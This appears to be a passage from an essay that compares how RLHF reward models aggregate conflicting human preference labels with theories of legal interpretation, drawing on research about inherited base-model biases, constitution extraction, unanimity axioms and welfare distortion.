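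That is less serious for reward models than it sounds, because one cycle among hundreds of responses may involve three poor answers that no trained chatbot would give. A more troubling result from Liu and colleagues is that a response that beats all others also becomes rare. With three raters, the chance that one exists shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

Both results assume that raters build their rankings partly at random, choosing a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. Real disagreement often has more structure. If raters differ only in how strict they want a response to be, and each prefers responses closer to her own ideal, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The five raters in the pet example fit this pattern. Cycles are more likely when raters differ in how they weigh competing qualities, such as kindness, accuracy and brevity.

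Even a single rater's preferences can be inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines repeated choices by language models, which sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model can produce this pattern by switching between several consistent rankings, which makes its choices look incoherent when they are pooled. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels reflect a single ranking.

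### Which author does each procedure construct?

In the pet example, fitting a reward model to every individual label produces an imagined person who likes the compromise best but would choose the flat refusal over it about two times in five. She is less certain than any of the real raters, none of whom wavers.

Majority labels give the imagined author much firmer opinions. In this example she shares the opinions of the three raters who oppose hitting pets, and you couldn't tell from her views that the other two exist. With other raters she might match nobody, because the majority can consist of different people from one pair to the next. If the majorities form a cycle, no consistent person could hold all her opinions.

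The conciliator's preference also depends on which responses the developer samples. If the developer samples fewer lists of punishments, she comes to prefer the refusal. Doerfler's imagined author had the same weakness, since what she meant in *King* depended on how much context a judge considered.

The refusal does slightly better on Dworkin's test of fit, because the ranking A > B > C agrees with 11 of the 15 labels and B > A > C with only 10. Training ranks the compromise first because its loss also depends on how confidently the scores contradict each label, and a high score for A raises the loss on the labels from the two raters who chose C over A. Training reaches this ranking without a principle to justify it. A judge might still choose the compromise on the ground that a good adviser avoids the answer that some people find worst, but she would have to defend that principle.

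## Does a reward model interpret the labels, or only fit them?

Dworkin's judge asks how much of the legal record a principle explains and how good the principle is. Training a reward model tests only how well the model fits the labels, because the loss doesn't measure whether the resulting ranking is good.

Raters see a tiny fraction of what a chatbot might write, but the reward model has to score the rest too. Many sets of scores would match the labels and differ on unrated text, so something else must decide between them. If that is an accident of engineering, the model only fits the labels, but it would be fair to say that the model interprets them if the deciding factor works like Dworkin's test of justification.

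### Labels that support several principles

Suppose every rater prefers the refusal to discuss hitting a pet over the list of punishments. The refusal is kinder to animals, but suppose it is also shorter and less likely to cause the developer legal trouble. Scores that reward kindness, brevity or caution would all fit these labels, but they would favor different answers if a vet asked how to hold a frightened dog still for an injection. A kind answer explains the gentlest hold in detail, a brief one describes it in one line, and a cautious one refers the vet to someone else.

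More labels would help here, because raters could compare answers to the vet. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a harder problem that no amount of data would solve. They imagine an observer who can predict everything a person will do and wants to know what she is trying to achieve. Her behaviour depends on her aims, which they represent as a reward function, and on how she pursues them, which they call her planner. The planner includes her biases and mistakes.

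Any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. On this measure, some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that she wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment, and a third is that she is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. Each needs only a few more lines of code than a description of her behaviour.

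A sensible explanation needs a longer program, because it must also specify her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. Reversing both the aims and the planner in that program takes hardly any extra code, and it produces a person who behaves identically but wants the opposite. We therefore can't even use simplicity to tell whether she is pursuing her goals or avoiding them.

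The point about reversed aims seems solid. The results about simplicity are less firm because they assume a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations need longer programs is a conjecture with supporting arguments.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about a person's aims or rationality that observation cannot supply. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

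The Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF assumes that raters choose the better response more often than the worse one. A model that assumed the opposite and reversed the sign of every score would give exactly the same probabilities. The labels alone therefore can't rule out the opposite assumption, although nobody worries about this and probably nobody should.

If raters usually choose the longer response, they may want detail, or they may want accuracy and mistake length for accuracy. The Bradley–Terry model allows only for random error in their choices, so it treats a systematic bias toward long answers as something the raters value.

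This still falls well short of justification in Dworkin's sense, because assuming that raters mostly choose what they want does not settle whether it is worth wanting.

### What the base model brings

Developers build a reward model by taking a language model, replacing its usual output with a single number, and adjusting the model to fit the labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that developers have typically made only one pass through the labels, to avoid overfitting. The original language model may therefore determine the scores that the labels leave open.

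*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looks for this influence in ten leading open reward models, four built from Google's Gemma family of open models and six from Meta's Llama family. Earlier work had found an odd difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same labels. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom".

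To see whether this result was part of a broader pattern, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each reward model scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. The researchers compared the words' ranks rather than their raw scores.

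On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. A model that gave some words high scores regardless of the question would have ranked them highly in both cases.

The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. In both families, though, the ten top-scoring words included more communion words than agency words on average. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

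A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing. Those differences seem to reflect how well the words score as answers to any question more than a difference in values.

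Christian and colleagues then traced the split over agency and communion to the language models. They took a small Gemma model and a small Llama model and measured the probability of each word as an answer. The split appeared in both the chat-trained and the raw pretrained versions, so it can't have come only from the raters who helped train the chat versions.

They also ran the mathematics of RLHF backwards. Rearranging the formula for an ideally trained policy gives the reward that would turn one language model, π₀, into another, π:

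r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)) + a constant for each prompt

The raw formula gives extreme values to junk words that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted each value by the word's average probability under the two models. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the weighted measure ranked all ten at the top. They then calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

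### Can labels remove the difference?

The ten reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, and used the same labels, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They trained on one collection of about 77,000 comparisons, and on samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from a second collection.

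On the collection of 77,000, the gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed for roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The two models moved toward each other on the words whose scores changed most. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

The number of labels mattered, but their source made little difference. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons. By that standard, the roughly 40,000 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference would be too few.

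More labels didn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. In an exploratory extension, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest sample size. A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so it may also preserve the base model's leanings.

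These experiments are limited because Christian and colleagues trained only small reward models and adjusted only a limited set of added weights, which may preserve more of the base model than full training would. One-word answers to questions like "What is the greatest thing ever?" are also very different from ordinary chatbot use. But the labels probably contain little direct guidance on that question, which makes it a good test of what shapes a reward model's scores when the labels don't.

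Malik and colleagues found a different inherited leaning using more ordinary text. They had reward models rank responses that eight language models had written to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank the outputs of their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This leaning was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Differences in response quality can't explain it, because every reward model ranked the same responses.

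Developers also have a practical reason to choose reward models from the same lineage as the policy. When Malik and colleagues trained a policy with such reward models, its average across nine tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60. Reward models from a different starting point scored higher on the benchmark but raised the policy's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. If developers therefore choose closely related reward models, those models are less likely to correct the policy's existing leanings.

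### Justification or bias?

Dworkin's judge also relies on convictions about justice that she didn't find in the record. They come from her education, her politics and the rest of her life, and can lead her to a different principle from the one another judge would choose. A reward model's inherited leaning has a similar effect. It influences the model most where few or no labels apply, and more labels at least partly override it.

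The parallel is much weaker when it comes to why each leaning exists. A judge who prefers the foreseeability principle thinks it is just and gives a better account of these accident cases. She can defend it, and should drop it if someone persuades her that it is unjust. Nobody selected the Llama-based models' leaning towards freedom because it showed the raters' choices in a better light. A developer that switched from Llama to Gemma to save money would change the leaning without noticing.

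A reward model's preference for its base model's own outputs is even harder to defend. Someone could at least argue that freedom matters more than love, but it is difficult to think of any principle that makes a response better because a related model wrote it. The preference is like that of a judge who favours briefs from her old law firm, which would not be an application of her political morality.

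A reward model can inherit abilities, such as recognizing a wrong answer, as well as biases from the language model it is built from. In tests by Malik and colleagues, reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models built from a Llama ten times the size.

Inherited values take the place of a justification but don't justify anything. A developer could supply one by comparing several base models, choosing one for its leanings and defending the choice, but the interpretation would then be the developer's.

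### Mistakes and like cases

A judge who adopts the foreseeability principle declares the decision against the aunt a mistake and no longer lets it influence her rulings. Training does nearly the reverse, because the labels a judge would be most inclined to dismiss have the most influence on the scores. A label's influence equals 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the scores agree with a label by a gap of 5, its influence is about 0.007. If they contradict it by 5, its influence is about 0.993, nearly 150 times as large.

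Reward models contradict many of the labels they were trained on, because other labels outweigh them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model whose training data included Anthropic's collection of 160,800 pairs. An earlier version, not trained on that collection, matched 57% of its labels. The later version matched 74% and scored the rejected response higher in the other 26% of pairs.

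Some of those labels may be mistakes. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. These rates exclude the 73% of all pairs where it found no difference. Anthropic's researchers had often disagreed with their raters, so errors would not be surprising. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could share a bias, and neither provides a reason why a particular label should not count.

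Reward models have no rule for deciding which labels are mistakes. This might matter less if they at least treated similar cases alike. A reward model scores responses on a single scale, so its ranking of responses to any one prompt is consistent. But the loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it guarantees very little consistency across prompts.

Suppose four raters consider the pet question for dogs, and three of them choose the refusal, while four other raters consider it for cats, and three of them choose the list of punishments. Scores that put the refusal 1.10 ahead for dogs and 1.10 behind for cats fit all eight labels as well as any scores could. They also amount to a checkerboard law that nobody intended. In practice the two prompts are so similar that a reward model's shared parameters would pull the gaps towards each other, and perhaps towards zero. The scores would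 then be more consistent, but the consistency would come from averaging the two groups rather than from a view about animals.

Reward models also give different scores to answers that should score the same. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues includes a test with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and keeps the differences among correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. The model with the best overall result on the benchmark scored 81 out of 100 on this test.

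Tone can matter too. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the chosen response became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the rejected response rose by 13%. This effect is small, but a judge could not defend a rule that even slightly favored plaintiffs who sounded more positive.

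### Reward models that write principles

Reward models that output only a number give no reasons, but generative reward models write an assessment before they give a verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that the score can be the log-probability that the model writes "A" as its verdict, given the prompt and both responses. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a general-purpose generative reward model that also produces the principles it scores by.

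*Writing-Zero* (2025) does this for creative writing. Its reward model starts from a fixed list of general writing principles, adds new ones for the request and pair of responses, writes a critique and scores each response. For the pet question, such a model might write "do not help anyone hurt an animal" and "address the owner's actual problem", and judge the responses against both.

This looks much more like interpretation, but the training data made the task easier. The developers kept roughly 10,000 of about 30,000 pairs of written pieces, selecting pairs in which the chosen response had a high score and the gap between the two scores was wide. This selection tends to remove close cases, where a judge most needs a principle.

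*RewardAnything* (2025) scores each response from 1 to 5 against a principle the user supplies. The model's instructions tell it to put that principle above "typical general preferences", but not to endorse harmful content. If the principle changes from "protect animals" to "be brief", the scores should change too, and anyone can check whether they do.

That check matters because a written reason may not be what produced the score. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) uses a language model to extract the principles, stated or implied, from a reward model's written reasoning. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits critiques into single claims to compare them with human ones, and forbids the model that does the splitting from inferring a reason from the final verdict. Both methods identify the reasons in the text, but neither shows that the verdict would have been different without them.

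Judges face the same suspicion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that legal theory has never solved the problem of judges who decide first and rationalise afterwards. But a judge's published reasons have consequences even if she began with a hunch, because lawyers can quote them back to her in the next case. A principle that a reward model writes for one prompt is normally discarded before the next. Unless the developer stores these principles and requires later scores to be consistent with them, the model can apply a principle of kindness to animals to a prompt about dogs and ignore it in one about cats.

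### Recovering principles from labels

Another approach looks for principles that cover the whole collection of labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the raters' choices and searches for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works in the opposite direction, starting with written principles that a model follows to give the feedback used in training.

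A language model first reads each pair with the rater's choice and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The procedure drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help reconstruct the labels. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top few become the constitution.

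Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a collection with four raters per pair, to test how many of the majority labels such constitutions recover. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these labels without a constitution, and adding one left its agreement about the same. The result therefore can't separate the effect of the principles from GPT-4o's existing tendencies.

The researchers therefore reversed every label and started again. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed test labels, which implies about 73% agreement with the originals. With a constitution extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66%. In a larger run with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, agreement was 34% without a constitution and 61% with one. The principles carry information about the labels, but even with them GPT-4o disagreed with more than a third.

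The result also depends on which model applies the constitution. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same principles for the reversed labels, did no better than chance. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes the model that proposes principles, the model that applies them, and the rule that combines the principles' votes. It defines a principle's coverage as the share of pairs it applies to, and its accuracy as the share of those pairs where its vote matches the label. Low accuracy may come from the principle or from the model applying it.

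Findeis and colleagues report both figures for some principles that few people would defend. Each cell gives accuracy, with coverage in brackets.

| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |
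| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |

The preference for excessive length passes a modest test of fit in all three collections. Dworkin's judge would probably still reject it, because bloated answers help nobody, and would look for a sounder principle that explained nearly as many labels. Inverse Constitutional AI drops principles that explain too little, but it has no step for rejecting a principle because it is bad.

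Different runs may also produce different constitutions. Findeis and colleagues warn that a good constitution is rarely unique, and that quite different ones can recover the labels equally well. When they extracted constitutions for two groups of raters from different regions, one group's strongly favored concise answers, while the other's varied more, though many favored detailed descriptions. They also stress that a principle may match the labels without any rater having used it, and their software displays a warning about this.

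This is a serious defect for anyone hoping to discover what the raters had in mind. Dworkin would expect it, because several principles usually pass his test of fit. A written constitution at least lets people see which principle was chosen. A developer can read two constitutions side by side and argue about them, but can hardly do the same with two sets of reward-model parameters.

### Is alignment a kind of jurisprudence?

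In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo argues that judges and AI models do the same kind of work. A judge finds patterns in past cases and extends them to a new one, and if several extensions fit, she uses values such as justice to choose among them. A language model finds patterns in its training data, and alignment training supplies values for choosing among plausible responses. Caputo compares Dworkin's account of legal reasoning to Constitutional AI, and Sunstein's to methods that reason from stored examples.

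The comparison is right that past cases do not determine how they extend to new ones. Caputo notes that Sunstein came to accept that analogies need outside principles to show which similarities matter. Armstrong and Mindermann, working in computer science, reached a similar conclusion about behaviour.

But Caputo is describing the chatbot, for which the pretraining text is the precedent and human feedback supplies the values. In a reward model, the labels are the precedent, and pretraining helps to settle what they leave open. Applying the analogy unchanged would mistake the raters' labels for the principle used to interpret them.

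The pairing of Dworkin with Constitutional AI is also doubtful. Dworkin's judge finds principles by interpreting other people's decisions. A developer that writes a constitution and trains a model to follow it acts more like a legislature. Inverse Constitutional AI is closer to Dworkin because it begins with the decisions.

Caputo's practical proposal is more persuasive. AI would draft rules and examples of how they apply, and people would respond to both. Their responses would give some indication of which features of a case they thought mattered, information that an ordinary label doesn't record.

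### Which legal strategy does each resemble?

An ordinary reward model, which outputs only a score, most resembles the reader who imagines a generic author. Training constructs a single chooser, who need not be sensible or good. Doerfler's reader also needs a context, which the base model supplies for the reward model. But Doerfler limited that context to what an author could expect her readers to have in mind, and no rater expected the reward model to have a leaning inherited from Llama.

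*RewardAnything* is closer to Hart and Sacks's reasonable legislator. Like their judge, this reward model favours whatever best serves a purpose, within limits. But somebody states the purpose in advance, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a record.

*Writing-Zero* also resembles the reasonable legislator, but it attributes new purposes to each request. Nothing in the procedure makes the principles for one request cohere with those for another, so the result is closer to Waldron's collection of short stories than to a chain novel.

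Inverse Constitutional AI comes closest to treating the labels as the work of Dworkin's single author. It looks for a few principles behind many people's decisions, tests them against the whole record and allows for some decisions that do not fit. Someone still has to read the list and strike out principles such as "select the response that is overly lengthy", which is the kind of judgment Dworkin assigns to the judge.

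## How faithful is the result to the people who gave the labels?

A developer who deletes the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy" may well improve the imagined author. But the reward model will then match the raters' choices less closely, because they did tend to choose the longer response. Whether that is a loss depends on what fidelity to the raters requires.

Being faithful to the raters could mean agreeing with each rater's own choices as often as possible, or respecting the preferences that all raters share (unanimity). It could also mean reflecting the spread of opinion, so that a 60–40 split looks different from a consensus, or steering the chatbot towards the responses that benefit people most in total. A reward model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

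Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted scores as those of a "mythical" representative user. They ask whether a chatbot trained to please this user also pleases real users.

### Each rater's own view

When raters contradict each other, no single ranking can match them all, but the choice of ranking affects how closely it matches each rater. In the earlier example, three raters ranked the refusal first and the list of punishments last, while the other two ranked the compromise first and the refusal last.

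Training on every label ranked the compromise first and the refusal second, which agrees with each of the five raters on two pairs out of three. Training on majority labels reproduced the ranking of the three raters in the majority, which agrees with the other two on only one pair each. The majority ranking matches one more label overall but fits the minority much worse. Someone who cares most about the worst-served rater should prefer the ranking learned from every label, although training didn't produce it for that reason.

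### When everyone agrees

Respecting unanimity seems like a minimal requirement. If every rater prefers response Y to response Z, Y should get the higher score. Training meets this requirement if it can give every response its own score, because it then ranks responses by their Borda scores. Any rater who prefers Z to some third response must also prefer Y to it, so Y does at least as well as Z against every other response. Y also wins their direct comparison, so its Borda score is higher.

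Real reward models can't set each response's score separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest restricted case, a linear reward, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each response has a list of numbers called features, and its score is a weighted sum of those features. Training sets only the weights. This is roughly what happens when a developer freezes a language model and trains a new final layer on top.

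Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses can produce a linear reward that contradicts every rater. The table gives a simplified version of their counterexample, with invented names for the features. Three raters value accuracy twice as much as detail. The other two dislike detail and don't care about accuracy. Every rater judges every pair.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the three | Value to the two | Fitted score |
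|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.32 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, edited | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0004 |

All five raters prefer the edited version to the original short response. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.18 for detail and 0.14 for accuracy, so the edit loses slightly more reward than it gains.

The raters split three to two on all the other pairs, and those 25 labels largely determine the weights. To rank the edited version higher, training would have to put more weight on accuracy than on detail, which would fit the disputed labels worse. The five unanimous labels favor that change only weakly, because the two short responses are so alike that almost any weights give them nearly equal scores, and correcting their order barely reduces the loss.

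Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Conflicting labels penalise wide gaps in reward, which in effect caps the size of the weights. Comparisons between very different responses then most influence how training sets the weights within that cap. With an explicit cap on the weights, Hollender and Kraiczy get the same failure from a single rater who never contradicts herself, so disagreement is only one possible cause.

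The reversal in the table is tiny, and few users would notice if a chatbot preferred the slightly worse version. Ge and colleagues' proof also relies on near-copies. It shows that linear rewards are not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences, but it gives little indication of how often reversals happen or how much they matter.

Majority labels don't help, since they don't show which votes were unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that if a linear method uses only the majority's choice in each pair, it can't guarantee that a response every rater prefers to another will be ranked above it.

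### Can developers restore unanimity?

Ge and colleagues propose their own repair, which builds the ranking one place at a time. For each place, it starts with the responses that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. This works if each rater's ranking is linear in the same features, an assumption developers can't easily check.

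A more obvious remedy is a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the kind of network behind language models. However, the number of responses in their polynomial counterexample grows with the degree, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. A large reward model with few labels may therefore be flexible enough to fit every unanimous label in its training data, although unanimity could still fail on pairs outside that data.

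Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies unanimity, even on unseen pairs, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Real comparisons are far from meeting these conditions, but a developer could bring them closer by rescaling or reweighting them. Even ideal data wouldn't guarantee that the reward agrees with majorities.

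Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead let each response's score differ from the weighted sum by a small amount, which they call slack. They look for the smallest total slack that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference, and majority preferences as far as cycles allow. This is always possible with enough slack. They also point out that Ge and colleagues' proof uses an incorrect set of weights, which can be corrected.

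A new response has no slack of its own, so a deployed reward model must score it from the weights alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the weights alone get wrong. They tested the resulting model on 500 groups of five people, each of which had ranked four statements written by a language model. An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, and theirs reversed 0.44%. Of the remaining pairs with a majority view, the ordinary model reversed 22.7% and theirs reversed 1.7%.

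That is a large improvement, but the researchers measured it on the same pairs they used for fitting. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, a model can easily overfit to particular pairs. A test on statements the model hadn't seen would be more useful.

### The same labels with different stakes

Respecting every unanimous preference leaves open what to do when people disagree, and labels don't record how much each person cares.

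Suppose a chatbot can mention a free veterinary clinic when someone asks about a sick dog. One in five people in a town couldn't otherwise afford a vet, and they score the answer with the clinic 4 points higher. The others find the mention slightly tedious and score that answer about 0.49 points lower. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks the answer with the clinic 98% of the time and the others pick it 38% of the time. Overall, that answer wins half of its comparisons.

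In a second town, one person in five has had a dreadful experience at the clinic and scores an answer 4 points lower if it mentions the clinic, while everyone else scores it 0.49 points higher. The answer that mentions the clinic again wins half the time. If each person gives one label, the two towns produce the same data. Yet mentioning the clinic raises the average score by 0.41 in the first town and lowers it by 0.41 in the second.

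Gölz and colleagues measure how much this can reduce welfare by dividing the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that a number η controls how reliably people choose what they value more. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

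(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

They prove that the distortion of RLHF without the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point is at most the square of this expression. RLHF never matches the best possible guarantee, and for large η its distortion is at least about twice as high.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
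|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Oddly, more reliable raters make the problem worse, because they give the same label whether they care a little or a lot.

The penalty can make matters much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, A, B and C. C is popular and appears in most of the comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it, so the penalty in practice limits the policy to A and B. Nearly everyone gets a little value from A, while a tiny minority loves B. Both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of that minority, so it gets the higher score. The policy then writes B, and nearly everyone gets nothing. In such examples, distortion grows exponentially with η.

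That result depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. All these figures are worst cases and don't describe a typical chatbot.

More informative labels would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. The time someone takes to choose also gives information about how strongly they feel.

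A developer who knew everyone's utilities would still have to decide whether to judge responses by their total utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but many people would think the first response is fairer.

### How visible is a split?

Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences suggests that ordinary reward models barely capture disagreement between raters, though a model might do so without recovering how much they care. The study's small Bradley–Terry models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

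The researchers also tested whether a narrow gap between a model's scores for two responses could identify the pairs on which raters strongly favoured opposite responses. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a narrower gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, their own 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 when trained on majority labels and 0.44 when trained on all labels. Two much larger reward models, both among the best of 2024, also scored below 0.5, with Skywork (27 billion parameters) at 0.49 and NVIDIA's Nemotron (70 billion) at 0.40. Nemotron's gaps therefore tended to be wider on the disputed pairs than on the agreed ones.

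Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. In the same study, a judge using a standard prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked one somewhat less often in disputed pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%). When raters disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. Using a judge instead of a reward model may therefore just introduce a different hidden preference.

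Even if the scores are accurate, training the policy with a large β gives them more weight, so what users read exaggerates any split of opinion among the raters.

### Does the imagined author owe anyone a likeness?

Reading the scores as a description of a fictional person answers several of these complaints. Doerfler's generic author need not resemble any member of Congress to be a good reading of a statute. On this view, the fictional person likewise needs coherent opinions that make sense of the labels, but she need not resemble the raters. A rater can't complain that she disagrees with him on one pair in three, because any reading of a divided record disagrees with somebody. She can also have a settled view where the raters were split, since real people often have settled views on divisive questions.

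This seems right within its scope, but it is less convincing about welfare, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public presumably wants it to be useful to actual people, regardless of what the imagined author would like.

Unanimity is a harder test than coherence. The weights in the four-response example, 0.18 for detail and 0.14 for accuracy, are coherent because one person could apply them to every response without contradicting herself. But coherence doesn't rule out ranking the original short response above the edited one, even though all five raters preferred the edited one. Any single scale is coherent in this sense, so coherence can't separate good constructions from bad ones.

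Dworkin would say that the construction must also fit the record. For a reward model, the record is the labels, and a unanimous preference is about the clearest evidence in it. An interpreter could still reject that preference as a mistake. For example, if all five raters believed the same confidently stated falsehood, a developer who wants accurate answers would be right to overrule them. But in the four-response example, training overrides the raters' preference only because fitting it would reduce the loss too little, which is no reason to think the raters were wrong.

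The imagined author therefore doesn't have to resemble any actual rater, but this isn't a good enough reason for her to contradict all of them. Some researchers avoid the problem by not combining the raters into a single author, or at least by delaying that step.

### Keeping the disagreement in the scores

Zhang and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a mean and a variance instead of a single number. They treat the difference in reward between two responses as a random draw from a bell curve. A draw within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted shares of these labels close to the actual shares.

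On MultiPref, this model chose the preferred response as often as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%), and its score for detecting disputed pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.62. Another version, which predicts how many raters would give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 for detecting disputes on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at choosing the preferred response. These are real gains, but a detector that ranks an undisputed pair above a disputed one more than a third of the time will miss many disputes. Training also needs several labels for each pair, which many datasets don't have.

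A variance shows that people disagree, but not who they are or why. The chatbot must still respond, so the developer has to decide how to handle high variance in training. The developer could train the chatbot to avoid divisive responses, which would favour bland ones, or remove disputed pairs, which would give the base model's leanings more influence. Zhang and colleagues used their detector to find divisive prompts in a benchmark. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge had always preferred compliance. They recommend leaving such prompts out of general tests of ability.

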